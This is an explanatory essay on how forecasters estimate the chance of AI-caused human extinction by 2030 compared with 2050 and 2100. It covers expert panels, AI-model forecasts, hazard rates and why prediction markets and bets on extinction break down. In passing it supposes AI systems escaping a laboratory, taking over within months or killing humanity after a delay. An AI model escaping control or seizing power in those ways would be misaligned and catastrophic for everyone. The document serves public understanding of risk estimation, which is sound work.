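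A small change in the expected arrival date affects the probability of arrival by 2030 far more than the probability by 2100. The table gives the chance of arrival by each deadline, counting from the end of 2026. It assumes that the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the wait has about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.45 and 2.2 times its median. This spread roughly reproduces the panel's dates for a 25% and a 75% chance of arrival.

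| Median arrival | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2050 | 1.3% | 92% |
| End of 2048 | 1.7% | 94% |
| End of 2034 | 19% | 99.7% |
| End of 2032 | 31% | 99.9% |

Moving the median date from 2034 to 2032 adds 11 percentage points to the chance by 2030 and almost nothing to the chance by 2100. If the median is around 2050, moving it two years earlier adds less than half a point to the chance by 2030. That still raises the chance by about a third, while the chance by 2100 rises by less than a fiftieth. A small error in the median date therefore matters much more for a 2030 estimate than for a long-run one.

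Forecasters' dates moved by about that much in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed the work.

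On the curve in the table, the panel's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is only about 1%. The panel answered six months before METR's assessment, so new evidence explains some of the gap. But outsiders can't examine most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### Delay and response

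Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and will eventually kill everyone, with a constant hazard rate. If the median delay between its arrival and extinction is six months, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is 94%. With a median delay of two years, the chance is 50%, and with ten years it is 13%. All three delays give a chance of at least 99% by 2100.

Nobody can measure how long an AI able to cause human extinction would wait before doing so, because it has never happened and an experiment would cause the catastrophe. Tests on today's models don't help much. A test might show that a model can help design a virus, but not how long a much stronger system would wait before using one. An AI that still needed people to run power stations might keep them alive for years, while one that faced a rival might attack early, even at some risk to itself. Both scenarios are plausible,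 and extinction could come after the deadline in the first and before it in the second.

Arrival could also come in stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date when AI automates AI research from the speed of progress after that. METR's assessment moved him strongly towards an early date but only moderately towards explosive progress afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back. Paul Christiano is more alarmed, and said in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Even if people lost control in 2027, they could still be alive in 2031.

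A serious accident, or an AI caught trying to copy itself out of a laboratory, could also frighten governments into stopping AI development. If they stopped it for three years from January 2028, before superintelligence existed, the chance of extinction by this route before the end of 2030 would fall almost to zero, but the chance by 2100 would barely change unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. Such a warning could instead speed up development if each government concluded that it had to build superintelligence first. *AI 2027* has two endings, "slowdown" and "race", which start from roughly the same premises.

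Forecasts can change how people respond to the risk. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates together with a call for a pause. If companies pause in response, the dates will turn out to be wrong.

### Frequencies, theories and judgement

The best-known objection to all such estimates is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none works for extinction from AI.

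One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it picks. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Grilo, for example, argues from the lifespan of mammal species. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

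Forecasters also lack a tested theory for AI like the one they have for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, forecasters can multiply their guesses about arrival, danger and delay, but the formula doesn't test those guesses. A reader of the essay adds that the asteroid calculation has a natural baseline, the risk if nobody does anything, while AI has none because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product.

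That leaves judgement backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about this uses two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. How many forecasts would it take to be fairly sure that F's record would look better?

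Telling F and G apart would take about a hundred million events with the logarithmic score, a standard rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are one in a hundred of all events. F's average advantage on those is around 0.01, so over all events it is around 0.0001. Luck shifts the score on a single event by about 0.3, so such a small advantage becomes clear only over a huge number of events. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and result, it would take about a trillion events.

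AI forecasters face the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far this skill carries over to unusual ones, such as what would happen if something else happened first. An AI could easily make a hundred million forecasts, but we would still have to wait for a hundred million events to check them.

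The objection is strong against estimates of danger and delay but weaker against estimates of arrival, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They think clearly defined AI milestones are worth forecasting, and that a good record on some is evidence about forecasts of others. Todd's scoring is evidence of this kind. It also weakens their advice to trust forecasting specialists over AI experts if one must trust anybody, because the experts did better at forecasting AI progress. A record on milestones can't show whether the experts are also better at estimating the chance of extinction.

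### One in a thousand or one in a million

Most people can tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance well enough, but very small probabilities are harder to tell apart, and many estimates for 2030 are very small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction in the next five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

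One way to estimate the chance of extinction is to fit a curve to smaller disasters and extend it. titotal tries this with terrorism, for which there is far more data than for AI. Researchers listed over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and plotted the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people. On a logarithmic graph, that chance fell along a nearly straight line as the number of deaths rose. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years.

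The data cover about three orders of magnitude, from attacks with a few deaths to those with thousands, and the line has to continue for another seven. A slight downward bend would make the estimate at least 1,000 times smaller. The slope's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion. A curve fitted to deaths from AI would have far fewer points, all of them from systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

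When people rely on intuition, the wording of the question can affect their estimates more than anything they know. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, each lower by a factor of at least 600,000, although the participants had received no new information about AI.

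It isn't obvious which answers to trust. Asking for a percentage may push people towards numbers above 1%, and mentioning the odds of a lightning strike may push them towards absurdly long odds. Trying to be modest can also mislead people. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and says there is a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

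Splitting the problem into steps introduces its own errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how much success at one stage raised the odds of success at the next.

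The same mistake is easy to make with extinction. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 80%, the danger is 80% and the chance that extinction comes in time is 90%, which gives 58%. If it is slow, the three numbers are 10%, 20% and 30%, which gives 0.6%. The correct estimate is the average of the two results, about 29%. Averaging each part first and then multiplying 45% by 50% by 60% gives 13.5%, less than half as much.

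Experience doesn't correct errors about tiny probabilities, because that would take too many tries. If something has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each try, there is still about a 37% chance that it won't happen in 1,000 tries. You would need around 3,000 tries without it happening to be reasonably sure that the chance was lower than 1 in 1,000.

### Can anyone do without a number?

The usual reply is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply a probability even if they don't state one. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost when the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. A government that uses this valuation and turns the programme down is betting that the chance is lower. If it refuses to give a figure, it hides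 that bet from people who might dispute it.

The government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 1 in 80,000, but the graduates' two answers about AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, are on opposite sides of that threshold.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* says that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer cheap measures they can reverse, and wait for visible milestones before spending more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks. This approach is sensible, and probably better than multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion lives. But governments still have to decide how much to spend, and people who think a pandemic is likely will want to spend more. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase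 the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay points out that it is hard to be confident of this while holding that nobody can estimate the risk.

So the reply holds for risk in general, but it is much weaker for a figure tied to 2030. The government in the example needs to know the risk over the period its programme covers, and it has no reason to use 31 December 2030 as the cutoff. People who bet on extinction by 2030 do need the figure for that date, which is particularly hard to estimate.

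In a rough calculation, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is almost 400 times larger for 2030 than for 2100. For 2030, the low and high values are 1% and 65% for arrival, 13% and 94% for extinction coming in time, and Grilo's 0.01% and Colbourn's 90% for the danger. Multiplying the low values gives about 1 in 8 million, and multiplying the high ones gives 55%, around four million times as much. For 2100, with arrival between 80% and 100% and almost no doubt about the timing, the range runs from 0.008% to 90%, a factor of about 11,000. These are extremes, and perhaps nobody holds all the low values or all the high ones.

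The evidence about when superintelligence will arrive limits how high the estimate can be. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 can't put the chance of it killing everyone by then above 5%, however dangerous they think it is. The panel's dates from spring 2026 put the limit at about 1%, so the other parts of the estimate matter little. The dates that Lifland and colleagues gave in November put it at 35% or more, unless somebody slows the work down. Anyone who accepts those dates but thinks extinction by 2030 is very unlikely has to expect a delay, a low risk from superintelligence, or some combination of the two.

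## What do forecasters say about 2030, and how does it compare with 2050 and 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. People who expect AGI around the middle of the century have little reason to expect it to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

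Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who forecast every month. The catastrophe question was in the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. To count, a catastrophe had to be caused directly by AI and kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters also took part, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this question gives only the experts' medians.

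The experts also gave estimates under two assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The assumed speed of progress therefore has the largest relative effect on the 2030 estimate.

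Expecting AGI to arrive late doesn't fully explain the panel's low figures. Even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance that it will have caused a catastrophe by then. That figure is low partly because such AI might arrive only just before the deadline. But in the same scenario, the panel gives only a 10% chance of a catastrophe over the rest of the century, about the same chance that Evan Hubinger gives of every human dying within ten years. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

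### Asking AI models and asking in 2022

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard for which four models search the web each week and submit probabilities with a short explanation. The headline number is the median of the four. On 10 September, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

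These numbers can move quickly. About two weeks after Hubinger's post, Harford (2026) gave the dashboard's figures in *The problem with P(doom)* as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If he read them correctly, the 2050 forecast had fallen by at least a sixth in that time, which is a lot for an event up to 24 years away. A change in one model's forecast can shift the median of four. The institute also chooses the models by their score on a general capability index, so a new release can replace one of the four.

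The older study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in several fields, made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the results on AI, which are especially useful here because participants forecast extinction itself (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) as well as global catastrophe.

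| Forecasters | Asked in | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | global catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | global catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | global catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | global catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
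| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | global catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | global catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, yet the panel's experts give less than half the tournament experts' figure for 2100. The difference is probably due more to who answered than to the risk. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's AI questions. Of all the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement have worried about AI for years.

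The AI models' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%, close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% given by the tournament's AI experts. That may be a coincidence, but the models look things up before they answer, and the tournament is one of the best-known sources on the subject, so they may be partly repeating what the experts wrote in 2022. The four models' forecasts are also not independent of each other, since two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

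Some evidence suggests that language models repeat published estimates. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI ever causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The median answer from 1,321 AI researchers to the same question was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

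More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of capability, so the models may be doing more than averaging the views in their training data. But a 10% probability with no deadline is compatible with a fraction of 1% by 2030, so Kauk's result can't be used as a forecast for 2030.

### From catastrophe to extinction

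The 2026 forecasts in the table are for the death of a tenth of humanity, while a bet on extinction is about everyone dying. We can roughly convert one to the other using the tournament, where the AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 was about 6% of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Applying these ratios to the panel's 0.3% gives a chance of extinction by 2030 of between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 6,000. The ratios come from different people four years earlier, so this range is only a rough guide.

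The ratio is higher for later dates. For 2100, the AI experts' probability of extinction was 25% of their probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 18%. A weak AI might help someone start a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but killing almost everyone probably takes a much stronger one. Several tournament teams stressed how hard that would be, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. Other forecasters replied that an AI could use biological or nuclear weapons, or technology not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

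The deadline also affects whether nuclear weapons or AI looks more dangerous. When the superforecasters made their estimates, nuclear weapons already existed, but the AI that worried them did not. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%). For 2100, they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it (0.38% against 0.074%).

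Hadshar reports that after the tournament, participants answered again, this time assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because not everyone took part in the follow-up. Under this assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of their disagreement was about what AGI would do.

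### Risk per year

A forecast for 2100 covers far more time than one for 2030, so the two are easier to compare as hazard rates. The models' figures imply a 99.53% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI-caused catastrophe and a 94% chance of reaching the end of 2050 without one. A world that has already reached the end of 2030 therefore has a 94.4% chance (94% divided by 99.53%) of reaching the end of 2050. Spread evenly over those 20 years, the risk is 0.29% a year. The same method gives about 0.11% a year from September 2026 to the end of 2030, and 0.14% a year from 2050 to 2100.

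On these numbers, the annual risk roughly doubles or triples after 2030 and then halves after 2050. The low start makes sense if dangerous AI is still some years away or needs time to do its damage. The risk also rises within the period before 2031. It is only 0.01% in the first 12 months, so it must average about 0.14% a year over the remaining three years and a few months.

The fall after 2050 could mean that people learn to control superintelligence, but it could also come from a forecaster's uncertainty about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if it is. The risk in the first year is 0.5%. After 20 years without a catastrophe, AI is more likely to be the harmless kind, so the estimated risk falls to about 0.2% a year, even though AI has become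 no safer.

The annual risk may also be above the 20-year average for a few years. If all the risk between 2030 and 2050 fell in the first five years, the rate would be about 1.1% a year for those five years and zero for the next 15, but the models' published figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would not change.

The panel's hazard rates are almost flat, at about 0.07% a year to the end of 2030, 0.09% from then to 2050 and 0.06% afterwards. The years to 2030 account for 6% of the risk and 6% of the time left in the century after the survey. Such a steady risk is odd for a group that expects AGI around 2050. Some of the experts may be thinking of people misusing weaker systems, and others may be reluctant to write down a number much smaller than 0.3%.

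Hazard rates also allow a comparison between the models' forecasts and Hubinger's, which covers a decade. If the risk is constant within each period, the models' forecasts imply about a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by September 2036. Hubinger's probability is at least five times as high, even though it is for an outcome that is much harder to bring about.

All of these rates come from medians, and the median for 2030 need not belong to the same forecaster as the median for 2050. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians look very like the models':

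| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 6% | 6% |
| Second | 0.5% | 1% | 12% |
| Third | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Median | 0.5% | 6% | 12% |

None of the three forecasters expects the yearly risk to halve after 2050, although the medians suggest that it does. The first thinks that it vanishes, the second that it rises about ninefold, and the third that it hardly changes.

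The panel's real figures have a similar problem. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a single forecaster with the panel's medians would have to put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 24% to get 0.3% for 2030, but at 38% to get 5% for 2100. That chance can't depend on which date the forecaster is asked about. Progress could also fall in between, which would make it easier for one forecaster to hold all these medians consistently, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether anyone does.

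### A much lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the University of Queensland, gives estimates that look far more alarming. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and organisations took no extra precautions. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

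The researchers used a much broader definition of catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths, a threshold less than an eight-hundredth of the toll in the panel's question. It also included $100 billion in damage, even if nobody died, and the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The panel's forecasts for smaller harms are also far higher than its forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity.

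The way the experts answered may also have raised the estimates. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers, over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, MIT FutureTech explains, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The published figures are averages across the experts, and a few very high answers can raise an average more than a median.

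Some of the results are hard to take literally. The 24 risks include exposure to toxic content and AI working less well for some groups than for others. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of them more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The study doesn't forecast that, since the risks surely overlap, but its figures are easier to read as a ranking of concerns than as probabilities.

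Other reports of the study tend to leave out the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people, although a purely financial loss would have been enough for the experts' top category. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the definition, but then said the 2022 tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of it.

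### Who gives high figures for 2030?

Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, gives the highest recent figure. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an open letter he published to his family on 26 November 2026. He wrote that without "a substantial deliberate slowdown" of frontier AI, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is similar to a coin toss. He also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, because an AI has taken over or because everyday life is badly disrupted.

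Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits from its headline that Jurkovic's estimate assumes no slowdown. The estimate also includes futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge. If he thought there was a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that removed the danger, and that a third of the bad outcomes were extinction, his estimate for extinction by 2030 would be about 11%. Those two fractions are invented, but they show that the fair odds for a bet on extinction could be far below 50%.

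Even 11% is about 37 times the panel's figure for a much less extreme outcome, and 11 times its figure if progress is rapid. Differences in wording explain some of the gap, but Jurkovic must also think that powerful AI is much more dangerous, or quicker to do harm, than the median expert does.

Other insiders have given warnings but few numbers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected statements from nine people after Jacob Coxon resigned. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

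A panel can include people like Jurkovic without their affecting its median. If 34 of 339 experts put the risk at 50% and the other 305 put it at 0.3%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 5.3%. Among the AI researchers who answered the same question as Kauk's models, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Using the median limits the effect of a few careless or extreme answers, but it gives a well-informed minority no more weight than a careless one. In the tournament's first round, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's final median was one in a million.

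Forecasters sometimes disagree so widely that no single number represents their views. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A median of all 22 forecasts would depend largely on how many people the institute had invited from each side.

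Timing may matter too, because the panel's survey closed on 10 June, before METR published its October assessment of Anthropic and November estimate of time horizons. Someone at METR may also have seen evidence left out of the public version of the October assessment. A new survey could well produce higher figures for 2030, though the panel's answers for rapid progress suggest that faster AI alone wouldn't raise the median far above 1%.

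Public warnings are also subject to selection bias, because a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to write an open letter about it. Jurkovic described his numbers as personal assessments and, according to Faisal, has previously acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers.

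## Why does an ordinary bet on extinction fail, and how does paying in advance repair it?

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 30% and an optimist puts it at 1%. On most other subjects they would have no trouble arranging a bet. The pessimist might stake $10 against the optimist's $90. By their own estimates, the pessimist would gain $20 on average (30% of $90, minus 70% of $10) and the optimist would gain $9. But nobody can collect money after extinction:

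| | If everyone dies | If humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | wins $90 but can't collect it | loses $10 |
| Optimist | loses $90 but never pays it | gains $10 |

The pessimist can only lose, because nobody would survive to spend the winnings. If those winnings count as worthless, the bet costs the pessimist an average of $7 when the probability of extinction is 30%, and 10 cents when it is 99%. People buy life insurance because somebody they care about can spend the payout, but extinction would kill the heirs too. The optimist can't lose, so staking $90 million would be no riskier than staking $90.

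We therefore can't use the odds to infer what either person believes. A pessimist who is certain that everyone will die should refuse the bet, and a supposed optimist who privately agrees should accept it.

### Extinction on a prediction market

On a prediction market, people trade shares on whether a future event will happen. A Yes share pays $1 if it does, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. If Yes costs 5 cents and you think the event has a 20% chance, you expect to profit by buying. Buyers like you push the price up towards what traders believe, so people usually read the price as a probability.

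A Yes share in extinction pays only when its holder is dead, so it is worthless to anyone who plans to keep it. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted prediction markets, concedes in *Refuge Markets* that they have "an obvious problem forecasting the end of the world".

You might expect frightened traders at least to avoid No shares, but their fear makes no difference there either. Take a trader who puts the chance of extinction at *p* and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A No share will be worth $1 to the trader with probability 1 − *p*. Any other investment also has value only if the trader survives, which again has probability 1 − *p*. The same factor appears on both sides and cancels out, so the trader compares the returns as if extinction were impossible. (It wouldn't cancel for someone who would otherwise spend the money now.)

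With three years to go, a No share bought for less than about 86 cents returns more than 5% a year. Traders therefore have a reason to push the price of Yes down to about 14 cents, whether they think *p* is 1% or 50%. They have the same reason to push it down to about 5 cents with one year left, and almost to zero near the deadline.

Traders' incentive to correct a price is much weaker when the deadline is distant. A No share that pays $1 in 2100 is worth about 3 cents today to someone who can earn 5% a year. In June 2026, a question on the site Manifold about whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and a price of 14%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Buying No at 86% and waiting for the payout would earn about 0.2% a year, so even a trader who thought 14% was absurdly high would have little reason to correct it.

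Manifold's traders use a play currency called mana, so many of them trade for fun or to express an opinion. Someone who writes questions for the site under the pseudonym Scrooge McDuck thinks its extinction prices behave "more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets calls them "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more play money have more influence.

Manifold also has a question on human extinction from any cause before 2030. It resolves to No if at least one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. The criteria don't cover the case where nobody is alive. In the comments, a trader called jack explains the rules and says he left this case out as a joke. The question should then resolve to Yes, but he can't promise that anyone will be available to resolve it.

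When the price was 14%, jack defended it as high but not absurd. He also wasn't surprised that the question later traded below a similar one by Martin Randall that counted only extinction from AI. Those prices don't make sense as probabilities, because extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. In an ordinary market, traders would lose by making such a mistake. jack thinks rewarding accuracy, normally the great strength of prediction markets, becomes a weakness when the subject is extinction.

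Traders can still profit by reselling, since someone who buys Yes at 5% can sell at 10% if other people become frightened. Yudkowsky designed a Manifold question to make use of this. The question is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it closes without an answer at the start of 2027, and traders keep any profit they made by trading before then. This rewards people for predicting what other traders will think, so the price never has to match the real risk. In 2025 Yudkowsky's question stood at 13% and Randall's, on the same outcome, at 5%. The incentive to bet No on Randall's question may explain part of the gap, but Yudkowsky's probably also attracted more people who share his views.

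The payoff problem also affects questions about smaller disasters. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which few people traded, stood at 5% in March 2025. A commenter observed that in most of the cases that would count, AI kills everyone. Traders who bet yes can collect only if AI kills around half a billion people and leaves Manifold working.

### The Metaculus forecasts

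Metaculus, another forecasting site, gives its users scores instead of money. This avoids the problem of returns on investment, but users still get a score only if humanity survives, and in that case someone who gave extinction a 1% chance scores better than someone who gave it 20%.

To defend the 14%, jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that, a 50% chance that its arrival would go badly, a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95%, and a 40% chance that a fall that large would end in extinction. The product is 3.6%, and jack thought the true figure was higher because the steps are correlated. Yet Metaculus gave only a 1.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, which includes any extinction before 2030.

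His chain does treat every bad arrival of superintelligence as a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and he admits that the questions don't fit together exactly. But more direct comparisons look odd too. In October 2025, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stood at 1%, while will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) stood at 2%. Taken at face value, both can be right only if AGI has at most a 50% chance of arriving by about 2095. Rounding could explain some of the difference, and so could the choice of forecasters, since about 1,800 people answered jzima's question and only 142 answered will_aldred's.

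A trader on Manifold gave another example, a Metaculus question on extinction by 2100 that was conditional on whether OpenAI solved alignment by mid-2027. He said its forecast was higher than the unconditional one. A higher forecast could be reasonable for either OpenAI's success or its failure, but not for both, because the unconditional forecast has to lie between the two conditional ones. By December 2024, Metaculus showed 1% for the conditional question as well.

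### Paying before the end

A bet on extinction can work only if the winner gets something of value while people are still alive. Hanson suggested a market in refuge tickets, each of which gives its holder a place in a particular shelter on a particular date. People would pay more for a ticket if they thought a disaster was likely, and a holder could sell it at a profit before any disaster happened.

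In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson notes that a ticket's price would also depend on interest rates, local wealth, the number of places available, and the risk that a holder arrives late or that the shelter turns them away. He would correct for some of these by comparing it with the price of a ticket to a holiday resort. A worse problem for AI is that a ticket is valuable only in disasters that a shelter can withstand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill people in shelters too, so a trader who agreed with them might pay nothing for a ticket.

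A prepaid bet is much simpler. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is alive at the deadline:

| | At the start | If everyone dies | If humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | receives $100 | repays nothing | repays $200 |
| Optimist | pays $100 | gets nothing back | receives $200 |

Now both have something to lose. If everyone dies, the pessimist has had an extra $100 to use beforehand, and the optimist has gone without it. If humanity survives, the pessimist is $100 worse off overall and the optimist $100 better off. The probability that such a bet implies depends on interest rates, and some critics call the bet an ordinary loan.

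The idea of paying in advance predates the current argument about AI. A 2012 post on Econlib recommended it to people who expected the world to end that year, the American government to stop paying its debts, or machines to turn on humanity. A sceptic would pay the prophet $1 immediately. If the prophecy failed, the prophet would return the dollar with a normal rate of return "plus a little extra". In *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of the idea, one participant reported offering such bets to colleagues worried about the world ending in 2012, all of whom refused. Another summed up the method as borrowing money if you think the world will end soon, and lending it if you don't.

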